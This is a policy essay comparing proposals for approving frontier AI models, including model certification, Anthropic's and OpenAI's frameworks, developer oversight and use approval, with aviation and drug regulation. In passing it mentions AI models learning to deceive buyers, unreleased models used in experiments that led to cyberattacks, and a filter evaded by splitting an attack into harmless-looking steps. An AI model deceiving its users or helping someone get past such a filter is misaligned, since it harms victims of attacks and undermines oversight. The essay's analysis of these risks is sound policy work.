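Finally, Northfield receives a deployment card, which lists the permitted uses, the required safeguards and perhaps an emergency shutdown procedure. Any other use of Heron is illegal. Northfield can't use Heron before it has the card, even inside the company, which is stricter than a rule that covers only public release.

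The card comes with instructions for continued safety, which Salvador bases on the FAA's continued airworthiness rules. Northfield must retest Heron periodically, because new techniques can make an old model more capable. Northfield must also report harm and near misses, let inspectors in and tell the regulator about later fine-tuning. The approval doesn't expire, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it.

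### Where Salvador expects trouble

Salvador lists 13 challenges and grades most of them by how serious they are. A shallow challenge is one that he is fairly sure will not be a significant barrier. He calls a challenge blurry when nobody knows enough to judge. A deep challenge is one that certainly needs a lot more work if approval is to succeed. He grades five as deep:

- **Unsanctioned deployment.** A developer could secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, or win approval for one model and release another.
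- **Writing the certification basis.** The list has to cover harms that nobody has seen yet. Salvador thinks this may be the most threatening challenge of all.
- **Showing compliance.** Developers need tests reliable enough to show that a model meets each requirement.
- **The compute threshold.** A fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve.
- **Regulatory delay.** Approval could slow American developers enough to cost the country its lead.

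Four are blurry: faked test results, neglect of the required safeguards, the difficulty of putting numbers on risk, and the shortage of experts willing to work for a government. Three are shallow: secret training, the number of companies to regulate, and the burden on small ones. He does not grade the last challenge, that another kind of regulation might work better.

The grades for the compute threshold and for the number of companies don't fit together well. Salvador isn't worried about the number of companies because training a frontier model might cost $1 billion by 2027. But he also expects the cost of reaching a given level of ability to fall by roughly three quarters each year, because the computing power needed halves about every eight months and the price of computing power halves about every two years. A model with the abilities he associated with the threshold would have cost more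 than $150 million to train in 2024, and would cost about $1 million by 2028.

The regulator would then have to either keep covering models with those abilities and deal with far more developers, or raise the threshold to limit the number and let models as capable as those it once examined escape review. Salvador suggests tiers, with lighter duties for less powerful models, and would let the regulator move the threshold. Even so, the argument that few models need review is about the most capable models of each year, and it doesn't show that only a few models will be dangerous.

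Salvador's concern about delay has also become more pressing. He assumed developers released a new generation every one to two years, but in 2026 Anthropic went from Fable to version 5.2 in about five months. Whether or not that counts as a new generation, a regulator following his process could easily have been finishing one review when the next application arrived.

Salvador concludes that none of the challenges seems insurmountable. But approval consists mostly of writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them, and by his own definition neither will work without much more research. His most urgent recommendations are therefore for preparatory work on better tests, the conditions a model should meet before release, and ways to detect large training runs. He also suggests that the scheme might at first cover only release, with permission to train added later.

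### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposes a lower compute threshold than Salvador, 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's figure, but adds a financial test. The rules would cover developers that trained models with more than that much compute and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would leave out a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense later.

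The rules would cover four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would not cover bias, which Salvador would include in the certification basis. A developer would have to test for all four, publish the results and its safety procedures, and report on its overall risk at least every six months. It would also have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, protect its weights from theft, and engage an independent evaluator.

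Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, the agency reviews the published documents and can act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment, or the independent evaluation, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

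The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists optional safeguards against abuse of these powers. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with a faster route for emergencies, and to treat all developers alike. They could also adopt what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency could act only on the four grounds, not on its own assessment of the risk.

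This last option would matter a lot for Heron. Suppose the agency's scientists conclude that Heron could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, while Northfield and its evaluator both rate the risk as low. The agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or hadn't seen enough. But if the evaluator was competent and had full access, the agency would have to leave Heron on sale. The FAA, by contrast, can withhold a certificate when its own engineer finds a manufacturer's evidence unconvincing, even if no outside evaluator agrees.

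Anthropic has an understandable reason to want limits of this kind, since the Commerce Department cut off Fable in the same month under criteria it had not published. But court review and equal treatment would address much of that worry while leaving the agency free to disagree with an evaluator. The limits Anthropic wants go further than necessary and would prevent the agency from acting when its own expertise was most valuable.

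The restriction would matter less if the government evaluated models itself. Anthropic thinks a public agency could eventually take over from private evaluators, and Amodei mentions a body like the FAA as one possibility. If the agency found a model dangerous, its finding would presumably count as the independent evaluation and so be grounds for action.

### How much of this is type certification?

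Salvador's process is recognisably type certification, with an extra stage before training. Anthropic's framework is something else, despite Amodei's comparison with the FAA.

| | FAA type certificate | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Before normal service | Before training and again before release | None |
| What the product must meet | A certification basis | A certification basis, written during training | No list of requirements; the developer must test and disclose |
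| Who judges the evidence | The FAA, or people acting for it | The regulator | The developer and an independent evaluator, and possibly the agency |
| Action after release | Grounding | Suspension or withdrawal of approval | Fines, a ban on further models, restrictions in extreme cases |

Under Anthropic's framework, Northfield would train Heron, test it, publish the results and start selling without applying for approval. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, but companies have to write one only every six months, so the review might appear well after Heron's release. If the review was alarming, the agency would usually fine Northfield or ban its next model. Heron would stay on sale unless the case was extreme.

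Three of the agency's four grounds also concern the paperwork and the evaluator, and don't directly address whether the model is dangerous. The framework is therefore closer to the EU's AI Act than to aviation approval, and its main addition is the outside evaluation.

This is weaker than the system Amodei describes in the essay, in which a government would block a model that did not meet high safety standards. Axios reported in June that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. Six months later, the MONITOR Act goes further on the central point, since it would make developers wait for government approval.

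Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as the evaluators improve. They could turn the framework into an approval system with few changes. A developer would have to hold back each new model until the evaluator had reported on it and the agency had had a fixed time to object. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a new medicine, and Congress extended this to 180 in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Lawmakers would also have to leave out cabined discretion, which would limit the agency to checking the evaluator's credentials during the waiting period and prevent it from refusing a model that its own staff thought was dangerous.

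## The case against approving models one by one

Many critics of approval accept that frontier models can be dangerous. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the worries about Mythos legitimate but thinks making developers ask for permission is the wrong response. Other critics doubt that approval could work for AI, because they think it depends on conditions that AI doesn't meet.

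### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell identified six conditions that allow a regulator to approve medicines. They did not ask whether drug approval is the best possible system. The last column gives their view of frontier AI in 2024.

| Condition | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Fine-tuning or added software can change how risky a model is |
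| Identifiable companies | Patents and costly trials make developers easy to identify | Well-known developers, but less is known about companies that build on their models |
| Measurable risks | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs before human trials, and outside scientists take part | Developers share little, and their records are incomplete |
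| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug | Secret development is possible, though large training runs are hard to hide from data centres |
| An industry that regulators can supervise | A manageable number of companies | Few companies now, but cheaper training could bring in many more |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of models, partly because the product is hard to define. Seeing who is developing frontier models may be easier than defining the product, because training one takes vast quantities of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. An article in Just Security calls this supply a chokepoint that governments can use.

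Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps above all, measuring the risks. In a drug trial, many patients take the same molecule, so the regulator can count cases of liver damage and estimate how common it will be. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, and testers can only try the scenarios they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

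Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, goes further and argues that certifying a model would provide "at most a false sense of security". But Lyons praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and holding the model back. If a developer's tests can reveal a dangerous ability before release, a regulator's tests can too. Approval would require something closer to showing that a model has no dangerous abilities, which is much harder.

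Aviation regulators don't have large samples either. When Boeing estimated how often a 787 battery would vent, no 787 was in service. Engineers can make such estimates because they know how the parts work and can analyse what happens when one fails, though Boeing's estimate turned out to be badly wrong. An AI regulator would lack the FDA's statistics and much of the engineers' understanding, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights. This is probably the strongest objection to approving models today.

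Approving AI models may become workable, and Carpenter and Ezell say their analysis does not prove it impossible. The FDA did not start with all six conditions in place. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against a drug only once it was on sale, and approval and modern trial methods took decades to develop together. Approval encouraged better testing because companies had to satisfy a regulator with a higher standard than their own. A government that waits for good tests before requiring any could wait a long time. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that if regulators learn gradually, a catastrophe may happen before they have learned enough.

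Even the FDA doesn't fully meet the conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Salvador's scheme, which relies on developers to keep retesting their models after release, could run into the same problem.

### Whether an agency could do the work

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the US government could run a licensing system for AI. They thought no agency had the resources even to audit AI systems, and a licensing agency would also need experts to write the criteria, decide on applications and catch violations. The FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that used AI, but those had narrow uses. Guha and colleagues also expected that more models would need a licence as training became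 cheaper.

Guha and colleagues were also unsure whether licensing would address the right danger. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, chatbots had given students advice on how to start a pandemic. But Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that poorly regulated laboratories might be the bigger problem.

Their doubts about the danger now look much weaker, at least for hacking, because a model can carry out an attack for its user, which Wikipedia can't do. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

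Governments also have more capacity than in 2023. The British institute was just being set up then, and CAISI now tests models from the leading American developers. A draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license outside auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. State laws already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which an agency could check.

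But CAISI is still fragile. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in June 2026 that officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the period after Mythos under a stop-work order. Ball also wrote that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get a model as capable as Mythos approved. More money would help with staffing, but someone would still have to write the standard for approving models.

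### Harm that depends on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that examining the model is often the wrong way to prevent harm. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they point out that a model usually lacks the context of a request. A request for an email telling customers to click a link might come from a bank or a thief, and a model strict enough to refuse the thief would also refuse the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

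O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example favors their argument because a thief can write a convincing email without AI, but the argument is weaker when the model supplies a rare skill. If Mythos can carry out a 32-step attack, the number of people who can attempt one depends heavily on who has access to Mythos.

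Narayanan and Kapoor updated their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They accept that people will misuse AI, but they want a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to restrict activity before any harm has been demonstrated, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

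An approval law passed by Congress would not bypass normal lawmaking. It would restrict products before they had caused harm, but aircraft type certification does too. The comparison with aircraft is weakest on the burden placed on people who aren't responsible for the harm. Aircraft certification is mostly about preventing accidents, such as a battery fire caused by a fault in the aircraft, while much of the case for approving AI models is about preventing misuse. A model may be working exactly as its developer intended when a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers.

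Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restricting models would help for long. Adversaries can match the best models within months, and a longer delay would require ever wider controls over what people can build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws, and although anyone could download them, they became an important part of defending software.

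Opponents of approving models one by one concede that short tests before release could give defenders more time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Even a few weeks could help a hospital that needs to fix its software. But a fixed delay, with early access for defenders, would provide that time without anyone having to judge whether the model was safe.

Later incidents showed that a model can cause harm without any outside user. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how AI companies' experiments with unreleased models that summer led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the US. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that badly designed experiments are also a matter of context. The incidents are a problem for supporters of approval too,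 because a regulator who first examined these models at release would have been too late to prevent the attacks.

### Who gains from approval

Lyons argues that approval would protect companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which can afford compliance costs that would keep a start-up out of the market. On this view, Sam Altman's request to the Senate for licensing in 2023 should have been little surprise to economists. Guha and colleagues point to medicine, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. They also cite evidence that lobbying by doctors makes states more likely to require licences for healthcare jobs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval would probably also hurt university laboratories and open-source developers.

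Anthropic is an obvious target for this criticism because it wants rules that resemble its existing practices. It published a safety policy in September 2023, and Guha and colleagues observed that the policy's commitments on testing before release could easily become a licensing system. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, so any advantage would mostly be over newer rivals.

Compliance would take a larger share of the budget of a company that has just crossed the threshold than of a much larger one, even if smaller companies are exempt, as they would be under Anthropic's threshold. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one.

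Thresholds also can't remove the advantage of a good reputation. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company the regulator thinks well of can expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait. A new AI company would have no record to rely on.

But a waiting period would also hurt the leading developers. Ball explains that developers earn back a significant share of a frontier model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Each week of review would use up some of that time. Anthropic's framework has no waiting period, so Anthropic could benefit from its experience with compliance without losing those weeks of sales. A critic who suspects self-interest should find the lack of a waiting period more suspicious than the thresholds.

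### The power to refuse

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that an agency with power over releases would probably punish companies the government dislikes. Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have looked very different if officials could have held up all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute points out that officials wouldn't have to refuse a model, because the threat of refusal would be enough to let them demand concessions.

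Yet Londoño thinks the current American system may be even worse than formal approval. A law passed by Congress would require the government to publish its reasons, let companies appeal, and limit what officials could do. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions on Fable lifted. Londoño still opposes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks. But as the Fable case shows, a government can control releases without a formal approval system. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that governments improvise control when there is no actual regulation.

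Supporters of approval would rely partly on the courts to prevent abuse. But lawsuits are slow and models age quickly, so by the time a court overturned an unfair refusal, the developer might already have a successor ready. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could also punish a company by not answering its application. A deadline would solve this if the developer could release its model unless the agency went to court in time. However, an overworked agency might then miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

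It would also help if the law let the agency refuse a model only over listed dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, but left it free to choose its evidence and assess those risks itself. Officials would then have no legal basis for refusing a model because of its political answers. They could still invent a security concern, so they would have to give a court evidence for it.

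Critics also object that requiring approval would restrict free speech. Castro considers AI models closer to publishing than to medicine, and the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. China's tests for "core socialist values" show that a government can use this kind of power to control what models say.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the First Amendment protects AI. Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, argues that a chatbot's answers are neither its developer's speech nor its user's, so they get only the weaker protection the law gives tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect some models or their outputs but does not rule out licensing. A law about whether a model can break into computers would probably be much easier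 to defend in court than one about the opinions it expresses.

### The cost of waiting

Castro compares the months developers often take to produce an AI model with the five to nine years the FAA takes to review a new aircraft's safety. This comparison makes approval look slower than it would need to be, because the review can overlap with development. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate early in the project and was still developing the aircraft for most of the eight years that followed.

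Drug reviews are a better comparison, because they start after the company has finished its main trials. Guha and colleagues cite a median of 2.8 years for reviews between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. They add that the FDA may have become faster partly by relying on less evidence. Even ten months would be too slow for AI, since a model could be out of date before anyone was allowed to use it.

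Delaying a useful model deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but can't identify the people a delayed model would have helped.

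Ball argues that delay can also make AI less safe. Fable's safeguards were very restrictive in some areas, and Anthropic needed many real users before it could learn how to relax them safely. If only a few organisations have access to the best models, they also gain power over everyone else. These are good reasons to avoid long restrictions, but a developer could learn a lot from a limited release while the review continued.

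The harm from a delay depends on its length and on what the developer can do in the meantime. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers voluntarily allow two or three weeks of testing before release. If every model waits three weeks and development continues, the public gets each model three weeks late, but the delays don't add up. They would add up if the wait also slowed work on the next model. This is a particular problem for Salvador's scheme, because developers increasingly use their models for AI research and the scheme bans them from using a model even internally before approval.

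Whether a review justifies delaying a model's release depends heavily on how reliably it catches dangerous models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's use of a new model is worth $2 billion to society and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $500 billion in harm. A one-month review that catches half of all dangerous models is then worth the delay if at least 1 in 125 models is dangerous. If the review catches only a tenth of them, at least 1 in 25 would have to be dangerous.

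## Regulating the developer or the use in place of the model

Someone can support binding rules for frontier AI but oppose approving models one at a time. Governments supervise banks without approving each loan, and they could supervise AI developers similarly. They could also wait until someone wants to use a model for a particular job, such as reading medical images, and then decide whether it is good enough for that job.

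### What a company regulator would examine

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, want the law to cover large AI developers and suggest identifying them by spending. Their sample clause applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Some who would regulate the developer prefer to set the threshold by spending rather than by training compute, because compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it worked on a problem for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. California's S.B. 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would almost certainly have left out o1-mini, although o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding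 and mathematics. Compute is also hard to count. Developers restart failed training runs and train models on text that other models wrote, and a law would have to say which of those operations count.

A regulator that oversees developers could examine things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include how a developer protects its most valuable research secrets, how it vets employees who might sabotage its systems, and whether it has quietly abolished an internal safety procedure. They also imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but using them together would be dangerous.

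Their main comparison is with finance. A failure in a bank's procedures may make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory can't normally become riskier because of something its maker does later. Frontier models are more like the bank's product, since their developers keep running, monitoring and changing them after release.

This is also why company regulation handles updates better. A rule about models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they were training, storing or running. Between reports, a developer would have to disclose any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk, whatever it called the change. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were big enough, but the next regular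 report could correct a mistake. The reports would also cover models that only the developer's own staff use, such as those behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of company regulation, from disclosure, through mandatory risk officers and outside auditors, to the operating licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face. The legal publication Lawfare discusses another version, a self-regulatory body, like those in finance, that would write binding rules for every frontier developer.

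Developers might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting their budgets among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and bankruptcy law, and that such splitting would be obvious in so small an industry. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from small developers. If training costs fall as fast as Salvador expects, by 2028 a company could build a model with the abilities his threshold was meant to cover while spending about a thousandth of the budget that would bring it under the law.

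Some American policy already focuses on the developer rather than the model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act scaled duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The September accord between the White House and six companies covers company controls, auditors and boards. It is voluntary, but its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

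### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same week as Trump's executive order, proposes combining company oversight with government tests of individual models. Developers would publish safety frameworks, protect their weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would also have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.

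CAISI could recommend changes to a model or its safeguards, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's proposal of the same title provision by provision.

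| Provision | OpenAI's proposal | Khan's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | CAISI tests and advises; the developer decides | Nobody can stop a release, and liability after a catastrophe does not undo it |
| Deadline | The developer can release the model if CAISI is late | The rule is weakest when the agency is busiest |
| Yearly audit | An outsider checks that the company meets its safety requirements | The developer pays the auditor, and few qualified auditors exist |
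| Public reports | Developers can redact security details and trade secrets | Developers choose what to leave out; a regulator should get the full version |
| Incident reports | Developers report critical safety incidents | The term has no definition, and developers can't observe what happens to open-weight models |
| Liability | No blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm | The proposal does not say how careful a developer must be |
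| State laws | Federal rules replace state rules on the same risks | Congress could remove working state laws years before the federal system is ready |

Khan also says there is no accepted way to measure two of the main risks, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI would have CAISI and the developers work out the measurements for self-improvement together, which gives the companies a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous. Definitions alone could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

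OpenAI's deadline rule sensibly aims to stop an understaffed agency from holding up every new model, as it could under the MONITOR Act. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI is late, which seems better than either rule.

The evaluator's lack of power to block a release is harder to defend. Publishing a bad evaluation would put pressure on a developer, because hospitals and banks might refuse to buy the model. But it would not deter criminals, and might even attract them to the model. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote for OpenAI that CAISI could help shift safety work towards preventing harm before it occurs, but an evaluator that can only publish the serious dangers it finds is poorly equipped to do that.

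### Approval at the point of use

AI medical devices show how approval can work when a product has one purpose. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first such product to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without.

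The FDA could judge these figures because it knew what the software was for, who would use it and what a mistake would mean. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes whom no doctor had already diagnosed with the eye disease. Doctors were not supposed to use the software on patients who had had laser treatment or eye surgery. This is close to the stated range of speeds and weights in an aircraft's approval, and much narrower than anything a regulator could write for a chatbot. (The FDA can also approve some planned changes to such software in advance.)

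Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks that regulating AI applications is broadly feasible and already under way, but sees much greater obstacles to regulating frontier development.

Approving AI models by use works only if somebody declares the use. American law defines a medical device by what its maker intends it to do. A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

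Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two other problems. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and a hospital that bought it would have little chance of noticing. Rules for uses can also apply very widely. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, H.B. 1709, which required risk plans for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They think a business might have needed such a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

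A government can avoid some of this by regulating its own purchases. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would cover the safeguards as well as the model. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in the framework because the government controls what it buys, but no such evaluation exists yet.

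### Aviation regulates all three

The FAA certifies factories and airlines as well as designs, and it approves particular uses. A twin-engined airliner generally can't fly a route that takes it more than an hour from a suitable airport unless the FAA has approved that combination of aircraft and engines for such flights. The airline also needs its own authorisation, which depends on its maintenance and crew procedures. The FAA can therefore refuse to let an airline fly a certified aircraft from California to Hawaii.

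The FAA also requires airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards in the company's own work, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking that the fixes work. The airline must name an executive who is accountable for the system and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. A 2024 rule extended the requirement to manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product, and gave them until 2027 to comply.

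This approach would be useful for AI developers, mainly because it requires a company to look for new hazards whenever it changes a system. A developer that wanted to loosen a filter would have to work out what could go wrong and record who accepted the risk. A researcher who thought managers had rushed a test could report it without going through them.

Boeing's experience shows the limits of relying on a company's own safety processes. Boeing had had a voluntary safety management system since 2020 when, in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. Workers had removed them during a factory repair, and nobody had recorded the removal. A month later, an expert review ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's safety procedures kept changing and confused its employees. The FAA has never treated a safety management system as a substitute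 for design approval.

### A weak filter under each system

The example of Northfield, the invented company used earlier to explain Salvador's process, can show how the three approaches differ. Suppose Heron can break into corporate networks, and Northfield adds a filter to block requests for attacks. The filter checks one message at a time, so a user can get past it by splitting an attack into steps that look harmless. A month after release, Northfield loosens the filter because security companies complain that it blocks legitimate work. Meanwhile, another company builds Heron into a tool that summarises patients' records for doctors.

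| Problem | Model approval | Company oversight | Use approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, staff use Heron without the filter | Misses it if the law covers only release | Can catch it through regular reports | Misses it |
| The filter has a gap at release | Catches it if testers try splitting an attack | Catches it if an auditor examines the filter tests, perhaps months later | Misses it |
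| Northfield loosens the filter | Catches it only if the change needs a new approval | Catches it if Northfield must assess and report the change | Misses it |
| The medical tool leaves out patients' allergies | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Can catch it in a trial of the tool |

Use approval handles the filter problem poorly because a criminal who wants to attack a hospital won't apply for permission. But it is the only approach likely to find the missing allergies, because people testing Heron for hacking would have no reason to look for them.

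Company oversight covers the most problems but depends on what the auditor examines. If Northfield's launch team can overrule its safety testers, a good auditor should notice. But an auditor who checked only Northfield's procedures would find nothing wrong if they were sound and everyone followed them, even if nobody had thought of splitting an attack. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI might find the gap itself, but Northfield could still release Heron.

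### The reply from supporters of approval

Supporters of approval can cite the 787 battery as evidence that a capable company may still release a dangerous product. An auditor who asked whether Boeing had tested for a short circuit inside a cell would have learned that it had. Only someone who examined the test, which involved driving a nail into a cell, could have found its flaws. The FAA's engineers missed them too, so approval does not guarantee safety, but they were at least supposed to judge the evidence for that particular battery.

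Rules for companies can also produce paperwork with little substance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how xAI complied with California's disclosure law by publishing a bare, general safety framework. Bullock also expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete for business by being lenient, because developers pay them. The draft federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have let CAISI license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, but Bullock found it unclear whether developers would have had to act on an auditor's warning.

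In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for more examination of models before developers use them internally or release them. In a separate paper, ARI argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A regulator that only checked whether companies kept their promises would have trouble regulating a company that rewrote them.

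Supporters of model approval also object that use approval comes too late. A faulty eye test harms patients one at a time, and doctors can report the errors and stop using it. But a frontier model may have been public for months before anyone applies to use it in a hospital. If it can help someone make a pathogen, the first clear evidence of that might be an outbreak.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to making rules for individual models the foundation of the system, and don't rule out such rules entirely. A law could cover developers based on how much they spend and still forbid them to release a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act partly combines these approaches, with government evaluators inside the companies and a Commerce Secretary who can block a release.

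## What a general-purpose model would be certified against

Before a Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model, someone has to decide which models are dangerous. The FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe by checking it against its certification basis, which depends on what the aircraft is for.

The FAA requires almost every system on an airliner to perform its intended function and to fail without creating an unacceptable hazard. The aircraft's own function is to carry people between airports. Its maker declares an operating envelope, the range of weights, speeds, altitudes and temperatures within which the aircraft will fly. Pilots must stay inside the envelope, so engineers can concentrate their tests there and at its edges. For example, *Certified Safe* quotes a requirement that a twin-engined airliner be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet up. An airliner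 that can do this at its heaviest permitted weight on the hottest permitted day can also do it with a lighter load on a cooler day.

A developer could declare an intended function for a general-purpose model too, such as answering lawful requests. That would hardly narrow the tests, because lawful requests include tax questions, chemistry homework and repairs to a company's network. There is also no request equivalent to an aircraft's heaviest load to test. A model that refuses a question in one wording may answer it in another, and nobody can reliably predict the second result from the first.

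Finding the hazards is harder as well. Engineers normally list a system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Paul, Prince and colleagues did this in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) for an imaginary system that uses a neural network to keep a landing aircraft on the centre line of the runway. They considered two hazards, one where the system stops steering and one where it steers wrongly. Nobody could list every function of Heron, the invented general-purpose model. Heron could also cause harm without any function failing, for example by writing working attack code for a criminal.

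In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), the FAA's European counterpart, suggests that regulators ask the makers of AI for aviation what their system should not be used for. AI companies answer that question in their usage policies. But a pilot who ignores such limits risks their licence and their own safety, while an anonymous criminal has little reason to follow a usage policy. Much of the certification basis for a general-purpose model would therefore have to describe things the model must not do, even when people try hard to make it do them.

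### Demonstrable, specific and comprehensive

Salvador proposes three criteria for the requirements. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that an experiment can reliably distinguish models that meet it from models that don't. Each should also be specific, with a number where possible. Together, the requirements should be comprehensive enough that a model that meets them all is safe to release.

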